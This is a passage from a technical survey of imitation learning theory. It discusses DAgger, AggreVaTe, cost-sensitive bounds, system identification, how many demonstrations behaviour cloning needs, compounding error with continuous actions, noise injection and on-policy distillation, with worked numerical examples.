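Here J is a *discounted* total, in which each step's cost counts g times as much as the previous step's, for some g below 1. The planning error ε_plan is how much better π′ performs than the planned controllers under the learned models, averaged over rounds. ε_model is the prediction error of the best single model on all the data, and γ_N is the average regret. H equals g/(1−g)² times the range of the one-step cost. The coverage factor c is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π′ visits a pair to how often the exploration distribution does. If π′ spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the exploration data, c is at least 10.

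The model has to be accurate where the planned controller goes, so that the controller's flaws show up, and where π′ goes, so that the planner can recognise a better option. The half of the data from the controller's own runs covers the first requirement directly, and the half from exploration covers the second only up to the factor c. If exploration never includes what π′ does, c is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee relative to π′.

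If the engineer fits the model once, using only exploration data, c becomes the average of two ratios, one for π′ and one for the learned controller. The second is unknown in advance and can be arbitrarily large. Interaction removes this second ratio, but H can still make the bound weak. With g = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, H is 9,900 and the highest possible total cost is 100. Even with perfect planning, no regret and c = 1, a model error of 0.001 allows an extra cost of 9.9. With c = 10 it allows 99, which is almost no guarantee. The bound still grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−g).

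Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. One task was to hover despite random forces. They fitted linear models to 100 new observations per round for 50 rounds. In a second version of this task, the controls took effect one step late, and they ran 100 rounds. The models could not represent this delay, so the second version was a real test of the agnostic case. The other task was a *nose-in funnel*, in which the helicopter circles a point four times with its nose towards the centre. This took 500 observations per round for 100 rounds. They repeated every experiment 20 times and tried three exploration distributions: small random deviations from the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the same expert with noise in its controls.

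DAgger learned to hover well with all three distributions, while fitting a model to exploration data alone worked with only one of them in each version of the task. DAgger also did best on the funnel with every distribution. Abbeel and Ng's method improved at first and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of expert data after round 1. For hovering, they also tried a method that adjusts the controller directly, without a model. Even with 500 observations per round, its average total cost was about 15,000 after 100 rounds.

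DAgger's hovering controller eventually beat the expert's too. Ross and Bagnell had computed the expert from the simulator's true equations, using a simplification that is accurate near a perfect hover. Random forces kept pushing the helicopter away from that point, and DAgger fitted its model to the states the helicopter reached. The expert only provides exploration data here, so its skill doesn't limit how well the learned controller can perform, whereas in imitation learning the goal is to match the teacher.

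A later method gets corrections from old recordings. *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, by Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues, deals with models that predict many steps ahead by using each prediction as the input for the next. The method runs the model from the start of a recording, pairs each predicted state with the recorded state one step later, adds these pairs to the training data and retrains the model. On one recording of a slot car, with positions scaled from 0 to 1, this cut the error 300 steps ahead from 0.54 to 0.03. The original model multiplied errors by up to 1.0122 per step, or about 38-fold over 300 steps, whereas errors shrank in the retrained model.

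The gain was much smaller on a second recording, and the original model did better at some distances. The task is more like handwriting recognition than helicopter control, because the controls are fixed in advance and the model's predictions never affect the real car. The added pairs can also contradict each other, because the recording shows where the car went from its true position, not where it would have gone from the predicted one.

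### Costs and the cliff

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, which can be a mistake. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a road beside a cliff. Once the learner has driven over the edge, the teacher only goes straight, which is easy to copy. A policy that drives over the edge at once might therefore disagree with the teacher only once in 100 decisions, yet fail for the entire run. Another policy might wobble harmlessly within its lane and disagree ten times. DAgger's loss is 1% for the first policy and 10% for the second, so it favors the first. This doesn't contradict the uTε bound, since u is about 100 beside a cliff and the bound then allows a cost of 100.

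Their remedy is AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), published the year after the thesis. The learner drives until a randomly chosen step and tries some action there. The teacher then takes over until the end of the run, and the learner records the total cost from that step onwards, which is the teacher's cost-to-go for the action. The learner adds this to the data from earlier rounds and trains a new policy to choose actions with a low cost-to-go. For example, it can fit a formula that predicts the cost-to-go of each action, then pick the action with the lowest prediction. The loss is now about 100 for going over the cliff and zero for wobbling.

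If the learner does all the driving before the random step, the bound is

J(π) ≤ J(teacher) + T(ε_class + γ_N).

ε_class is the average difference in cost-to-go, over the states in the data, between the action chosen by the best fixed policy in the class and the best action. The proof follows that of the uTε theorem, but uses the cost each action actually adds instead of assuming the maximum, u, for every disagreement. Suppose T = 100, the best policy disagrees with the teacher in 1% of states, and u is 100 because of a single dangerous bend. The older bound then allows an extra cost of 100. If the disagreements actually add 2 each on average, and the teacher's action is the best one, ε_class is 0.02 and the new bound allows an extra cost of only 2.

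This precision can require more runs, because AggreVaTe may get only one cost estimate from a whole run, whereas DAgger gets a correction for every state. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and using AggreVaTe to refine the result. The learner must also be able to observe the costs, which imitation learning was supposed to make unnecessary. Bagnell treats teachers who can't state their own cost function as a separate problem. These difficulties are smaller in structured prediction, because a program can often compute the cost-to-go quickly from the labels. SEARN's users already did this as a shortcut, and AggreVaTe's bound justifies it, although SEARN's own theory called for the cost-to-go of the current policy.

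AggreVaTe also has a failure case involving a cliff. A short, narrow road with a drop on both sides and a long, safe road lead from a fork to the same place. The teacher can drive the short road, but no policy in the learner's class can. The short road has the lower cost-to-go at the fork because the estimate assumes the teacher will drive the rest of the way. The learner takes it and eventually falls, even though some policy in its class could have driven the long road safely. The bound still holds, but ε_class is large because no policy in the class can match the teacher on the narrow road.

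Ross and Bagnell's method for reinforcement learning, No-Regret Policy Iteration (NRPI), swaps the two drivers. It takes states from an exploration distribution, such as the teacher's runs, tries an action, and lets the current learner finish. The costs now reflect the learner's own ability, so a learner that keeps falling off the short road will see that it is expensive. For any policy π′ in the class, the bound is

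J(π) ≤ J(π′) + Tγ_N + T·Q_max·D,

where Q_max is the largest possible cost-to-go and D measures how far the exploration states are from those that π′ visits, from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for ones with no overlap. With T and Q_max both 100, a D of only 0.01 allows an extra cost of 100, the maximum. At the fork, a teacher who always takes the short road provides no states from the long one. D is then large for the policy that the learner ought to find, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that NRPI will find it. Ross and Bagnell say that no known method can reliably move the exploration states towards those of the best policy.

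A bad teacher causes the opposite problem, since a policy that does nearly as well as the teacher may still do badly. Teachers in structured prediction can be bad when computing the best way to continue from a mistake takes too long. *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015) proposes LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search) for such cases, and the algorithm significantly outperformed its teacher on real datasets. It has an advantage over earlier methods when the teacher is poor but a series of small changes to the policy can still produce a good policy.

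### Choosing lists

Ross, Zhou and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Policies for Contextual Submodular Prediction*, apply the idea to short lists, such as news stories for a reader or sentences for a summary. They assume that the list's value is *submodular*, meaning that an item adds less to a longer list than to a shorter one, as when a second story covers the same event. Always adding the most valuable next item then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Ross and colleagues train one policy to fill every position, using partial lists that the policy itself has built, and prove that it approaches 63% of the value of the best list of policies in the class. On a standard summarisation test, it scored 39.15 for word overlap with human summaries, compared with 39.02 for an earlier method that used a separate predictor for each position. The difference is within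 the margin of error, but the single policy did better when training data were scarce.

### What carries over

In every setting, the current learner helps to produce the data or the costs, and a no-regret method updates it. Where the learner produces its own inputs, DAgger's guarantee holds unchanged: if something in the class fits the collected data, some learner in the sequence predicts well on the inputs it produces. As with DAgger, the learning method must be no-regret. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that this is a stronger requirement than the ordinary classifier that SEARN needs.

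Good prediction leads to good performance only under further assumptions, and these become more demanding as the teacher provides less information. Labelled data include the right answer for every input, so no further assumption is needed if the cost is the number of wrong labels. A driving teacher can name the right action in any state, but must also be able to recover from the learner's mistakes at little extra cost. AggreVaTe drops the assumption about recovery, but requires that costs be observable and that the learner be able to do roughly what the teacher does. Data from a helicopter show only what happened after the controls it received, not which controls would have been better. System identification and reinforcement learning therefore depend on good exploration data, and the no-regret argument offers no way to find them.

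## Is interaction necessary?

Ross reports a formal proof that no learning algorithm can guarantee good performance in general without some interaction, but the thesis's abstract doesn't include it. The argument below is a reconstruction from the ideas in Ross's earlier papers, and the thesis's own proof may differ:

1. Recordings contain only states that the teacher visits.
2. Two teachers can act identically in all those states and differently elsewhere, and the recordings can't show which of them the learner is copying.
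3. The learner will sometimes err, which takes it to states outside the recordings.
4. Once there, it may keep doing the wrong thing, and costs may stay high until the end of the run.

The weak point is the assumption that the learner will keep making mistakes. If more recordings can make mistakes arbitrarily rare, the learner will seldom reach states it hasn't learned to handle.

### How many demonstrations the learner needs

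Ross and Bagnell's T²ε theorem bounds how much harm a given error rate per step, ε, can do over a run of T steps. Foster and colleagues (2024) asked how many recorded runs are needed to make the error small. These two questions can have very different answers, because a longer run also contains more examples, so ε need not stay the same as T grows.

The reasoning is simplest for a teacher who always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose the learner chooses among M policies, one of which is the teacher's, and discards every policy that contradicts any of N recorded runs. A policy that has probability p of departing from the teacher at some point in a run matches all N runs with probability (1−p)^N. The chance that any policy at least this bad remains is therefore at most M(1−p)^N, which is below δ once p reaches ln(M/δ)/N. With a million policies, 1,000 recorded laps and δ = 1%,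 this threshold is about 1.8%.

This calculation does not use the length of a lap. If a failed lap adds a total loss of 1, the learner's average loss per lap exceeds the teacher's by at most 0.018. If every step after a departure can add a loss of 1, the difference is at most 18 for a lap of 1,000 decisions, and this bound grows in proportion to T, not T². The older theorem remains true and gives the same bound here, because a policy that makes one mistake in 1.8% of its laps has an ε of 0.000018, which makes T²ε equal to 18.

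Foster and colleagues extended the result to teachers who act partly at random, so that no policy can match every recorded action. Their learner minimises the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to each recorded action. The sum of these losses over a run measures how probable the policy makes the teacher's whole sequence of choices, so the learner fits entire runs instead of isolated decisions. If R is the largest possible total cost of a run, the extra cost is roughly R·ln(M/δ)/N for a deterministic teacher and R·√(ln(M/δ)/N) for a random one. In the example above, the extra cost for a random teacher is about 14% of R, so random teachers need many more recordings.

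Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the class of policies, interactive methods can't improve on this in the worst case. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes cloning with the right loss as optimal when the teacher is reliable and the learner can represent the teacher's policy exactly.

Ross's claim is therefore false for tasks that meet these conditions, but it could still hold for other tasks, since he qualifies it with "in general". The Super Tux Kart experiment probably didn't meet the conditions, because no linear rule is likely to have reproduced a person's steering exactly. That would explain why more laps of human driving didn't help.

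The result also requires that the number of candidate policies not grow too quickly with the length of the task. Rajaraman and colleagues (2020) studied teachers who may follow a different rule at every time step. With S states, ln M then grows in proportion to S·T, and the worst-case extra cost is on the order of S·T²/N. They proved that even a learner that can query the teacher in the states it visits can't avoid this cost, because some mistakes can't be undone. If the recoverability constant is u, an interactive learner can reduce the extra cost to about u·S·T/N, while a learner with only recordings may still face S·T²/N. Cloning eventually works in that setting, but it may need about T/u times as many runs as interactive learning.

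### Continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a learner almost never reproduces the teacher's angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that N exact examples can be enough to learn a function to within about 1/N while the chance of matching it exactly remains zero. The error rate in the T²ε theorem is then 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. When the teacher is deterministic, Foster and colleagues' analysis has the same problem because it also depends on exact agreement.

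Simchowitz and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. Let x be a machine's deviation from its target and u its control input (here not the recoverability constant). The next deviation is 1.1x + u on one machine and −1.1x + u on another. Only the teacher knows which machine is in use, and its first action puts the machine on target, where it stays. The two machines behave identically at x = 0, so the recordings there are identical too.

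The learner's first action is slightly off and leaves x at 0.001. Near the target, any smooth policy is roughly u = kx for some number k. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.1 + k on one machine and by −1.1 + k on the other. Whatever k is, at least one of these factors is 1.1 or more in size, so on one machine the deviation reaches at least 0.117 after 50 steps and 13.8 after 100. The learner could have found out which machine it was controlling by asking the teacher what to do at x = 0.001.

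In this small example, a policy with memory can avoid the problem by observing how the machine responds. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no such approach works in machines with enough dimensions, and about 43 are enough for a task of 100 steps. If the machine is unstable without the teacher's control, the learner's error in use can be on the order of 2^T times its error on the teacher's states, up to a fixed ceiling. This holds for every method of learning from recordings and every type of policy. The learner must halve its error on the recordings for each extra step in the task, so the number of demonstrations has to grow exponentially with the number of steps. For continuous control, this result comes close to proving Ross's claim.

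Error can grow exponentially even in stable machines, where a disturbance dies out if nobody touches the controls. But the learner has to use the controls to copy the teacher, and controls that steady one machine can destabilise another that looks the same in the recordings. The proven factor here is 1.05^T, or about 130 for 100 steps, again up to a ceiling, and it applies to smooth policies whose randomness doesn't depend on the state. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a machine, every learned policy did worse than purely random controls, and the cloned policy got worse as training went on, although its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling.

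*Action chunking*, where the policy chooses several actions at once and executes them without feedback in between, avoided the exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute this to the machine's own stability, which damps disturbances during each chunk. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that chunking also helps in simulated robot tasks where the policy receives the complete state, so it does more than make up for missing information.

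Another option is to round actions to a fixed set, which makes exact agreement possible again. But rounding introduces an error that Simchowitz and colleagues warn can also compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that even with a stable machine and a smooth teacher, the worst-case loss is at least proportional to T times the sum of the rounding error and the error from limited data. More demonstrations reduce only the error from limited data.

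### Adding noise to demonstrations

The two-machine example also suggests a remedy that needs no interaction. While the teacher is in control, an engineer can push the machine off target at random and record how the teacher tries to correct it. At x = 0.05 the teacher's correction is −0.055 on one machine and +0.055 on the other, so a single push can tell the machines apart. The recording must contain the action the teacher intended, without the added push, or the learner will copy the pushes too.

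Simchowitz and colleagues cite 2017 work by Laskey and colleagues as an example of changing how the teacher's data are collected so that they cover failures. When noise is added during the demonstrations, the teacher shows how to recover, whereas Pomerleau's shifted road images required a formula for the recovery.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning can succeed with data of this kind. The teacher's states must be spread out smoothly, and the teacher must be able to steady the machine. If the learned policy is also smooth and its error on the demonstrations is small enough, its error in use is at most proportional to T times that error, plus a term for states near the edge of the data. Random noise in the controls can produce this spread if the controls can push the machine in every direction. In the simulated control tasks in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection*, a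 mixture of noisy and clean demonstrations worked well, though the choice mattered less when data were plentiful.

Someone still has to choose the noise. If it is too weak, the data won't include the states the learner's mistakes lead to, and if it is too strong, the teacher may fail at the task or damage the machine. Random noise also doesn't resemble the learner's systematic mistakes. For example, a few random button presses during the planner's runs might rarely have left Mario stuck against an obstacle. DAgger finds such states without anyone having to anticipate them.

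When noise injection succeeds, it shows that interaction itself is not necessary, because the learner never acts during training. The learner needs data on how to recover, and interaction is one way to get it. Similarly, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, advises checking data coverage, the length of history or action chunks, training choices and changes in conditions during use before blaming supervised learning itself for failed imitation.

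### When no available policy is exactly right

A learner may be unable to reproduce its teacher exactly, as when a small language model imitates a large one or a robot sees less than its human teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that compounding errors can then return. They compare the learner's and teacher's probabilities for entire runs using the squared *Hellinger distance*, which ranges from 0, when the two are identical, to 2. Even if the best policy available to the learner is only ε² from the teacher's, training with log loss can produce one about ε²T away. With ε² = 0.0005 and T = 1,000, that is about 0.5.

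Interaction may not solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that minimises a sum of losses over individual steps, including the losses used in interactive imitation learning, must lose a factor of T in the worst case. This is compatible with DAgger's guarantee, which already multiplies the best policy's error by T.

The recordings contain enough information to avoid the problem. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator keeps the learner's distance within a constant multiple of the best possible, however long the runs are, but it requires an optimisation that is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant multiple for a simplified type of language model. The obstacle is computation, and it is unclear how far interaction can reduce it.

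*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a case where interaction is provably necessary. Suppose a teacher often has several equally good actions and chooses among them based on irrelevant details of what it sees. Predicting its choices may take an enormous model, even though a small one can predict the cost-to-go of each action. The paper's algorithm, OVI, queries the teacher for actions in the states the learner reaches and uses the answers to find a suitable cost-to-go function. Unlike AggreVaTe, it never observes costs. The number of queries it needs depends on how many cost-to-go functions the learner must consider, regardless of how complicated the teacher's policy is. However, its bound depends much more steeply on the horizon T, growing as T⁵ even before counting the larger total costs that long tasks can have.

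Without interaction, the number of recordings may have to grow in proportion to the number of states, even in tasks with two decisions and two candidate cost-to-go functions. OVI can solve these tasks with one query in a state that the teacher doesn't visit. Viano and colleagues also give a three-state example in which more recordings never help a learner that chooses actions purely by their estimated cost-to-go. Two actions look equally good, but the teacher uses only one of them. The learner picks between them at random, so it often reaches a state that the recordings don't cover, where the two candidate functions give different best actions. Its expected loss is at least 1/4 on one of two possible tasks, however many recordings it has.

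In their experiments on four standard control tasks, the teacher was a neural network with two layers of 64 units, and the learners had 2 to 64 units per layer. The learners received either ten recorded runs or ten rounds of corrections. Cloning and DAgger both did well when the learner was as large as the teacher but got worse as it shrank, while OVI did well even at the smallest size. DAgger's corrections alone therefore did not make up for a learner too small to copy the teacher's actions.

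### Teachers who make mistakes

On-policy distillation often beats cloning even when student and teacher have the same architecture, so the student being too small can't fully explain the advantage. Sriraman and colleagues propose that the teacher's mistakes are responsible. In their model, a random action replaces the teacher's intended one with probability η at each step, and the student has to match the noise-free teacher.

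At η = 5%, only about 0.6% of 100-step recordings contain no mistake. If a mistake leads somewhere the run never returns from, the recordings contain almost no information about the later part of a correct run. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of recordings must grow exponentially with T. Their upper bound for cloning contains the factor (1−η)^−(T+2), which is about 190 in this example. When the learner acts, a mistake in the teacher's answer doesn't change the next state, so the learner can continue along a correct run and collect answers there. The corresponding factor is then (1−η)^−2, or about 1.1, if the error-free teacher is deterministic. For other teachers, the amount of interaction needed may grow with T, but only polynomially.

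This noise is harmful because Sriraman and colleagues' learner receives only the corrupted action, and the data may not include a recovery. In control tasks, adding noise to demonstrations is useful because the engineer can record the intended action, and the teacher then demonstrates how to recover.

The test used small language models that had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With a perfect teacher, cloning learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory would suggest. Sriraman and colleagues then corrupted each of the teacher's tokens with probability 20%, and after the first error they corrupted every later token. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from over a million interactions, while their version of on-policy distillation reached perfect accuracy. In their version, the student always writes its most probable token during training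 instead of sampling, and the loss accounts for the teacher's noise. Interaction was therefore necessary on this task, but it worked only with a suitable way of generating text and a suitable loss.

The table summarises when interaction helps, with "proved" referring to the worst case under each condition.

| Condition | Does interaction help? |
|---|---|
| Discrete actions, a reliable teacher whose policy the learner can represent, and a class of policies that doesn't grow with T | Proved not to improve on cloning with log loss |
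| A separate rule for each time step, and mistakes that can't be undone | Proved not to remove the T² growth |
| A separate rule for each time step, and mistakes that are cheap to correct | Proved to help, by a factor of about T/u |
| Continuous actions and an unstable machine | Recordings alone proved to require exponentially small errors; interactive guarantees need further assumptions |
| Continuous actions and demonstrations spread widely enough to show recoveries | Not needed to avoid exponential growth |
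| The learner can represent the teacher's cost-to-go but not its policy | Proved to help |
| A noisy teacher, where the goal is to match its error-free behaviour | Proved to help, from exponential to polynomial growth in T |
| No available policy is exactly right, and nothing more is known | Undecided; losses summed over steps can lose a factor of T with or without interaction |
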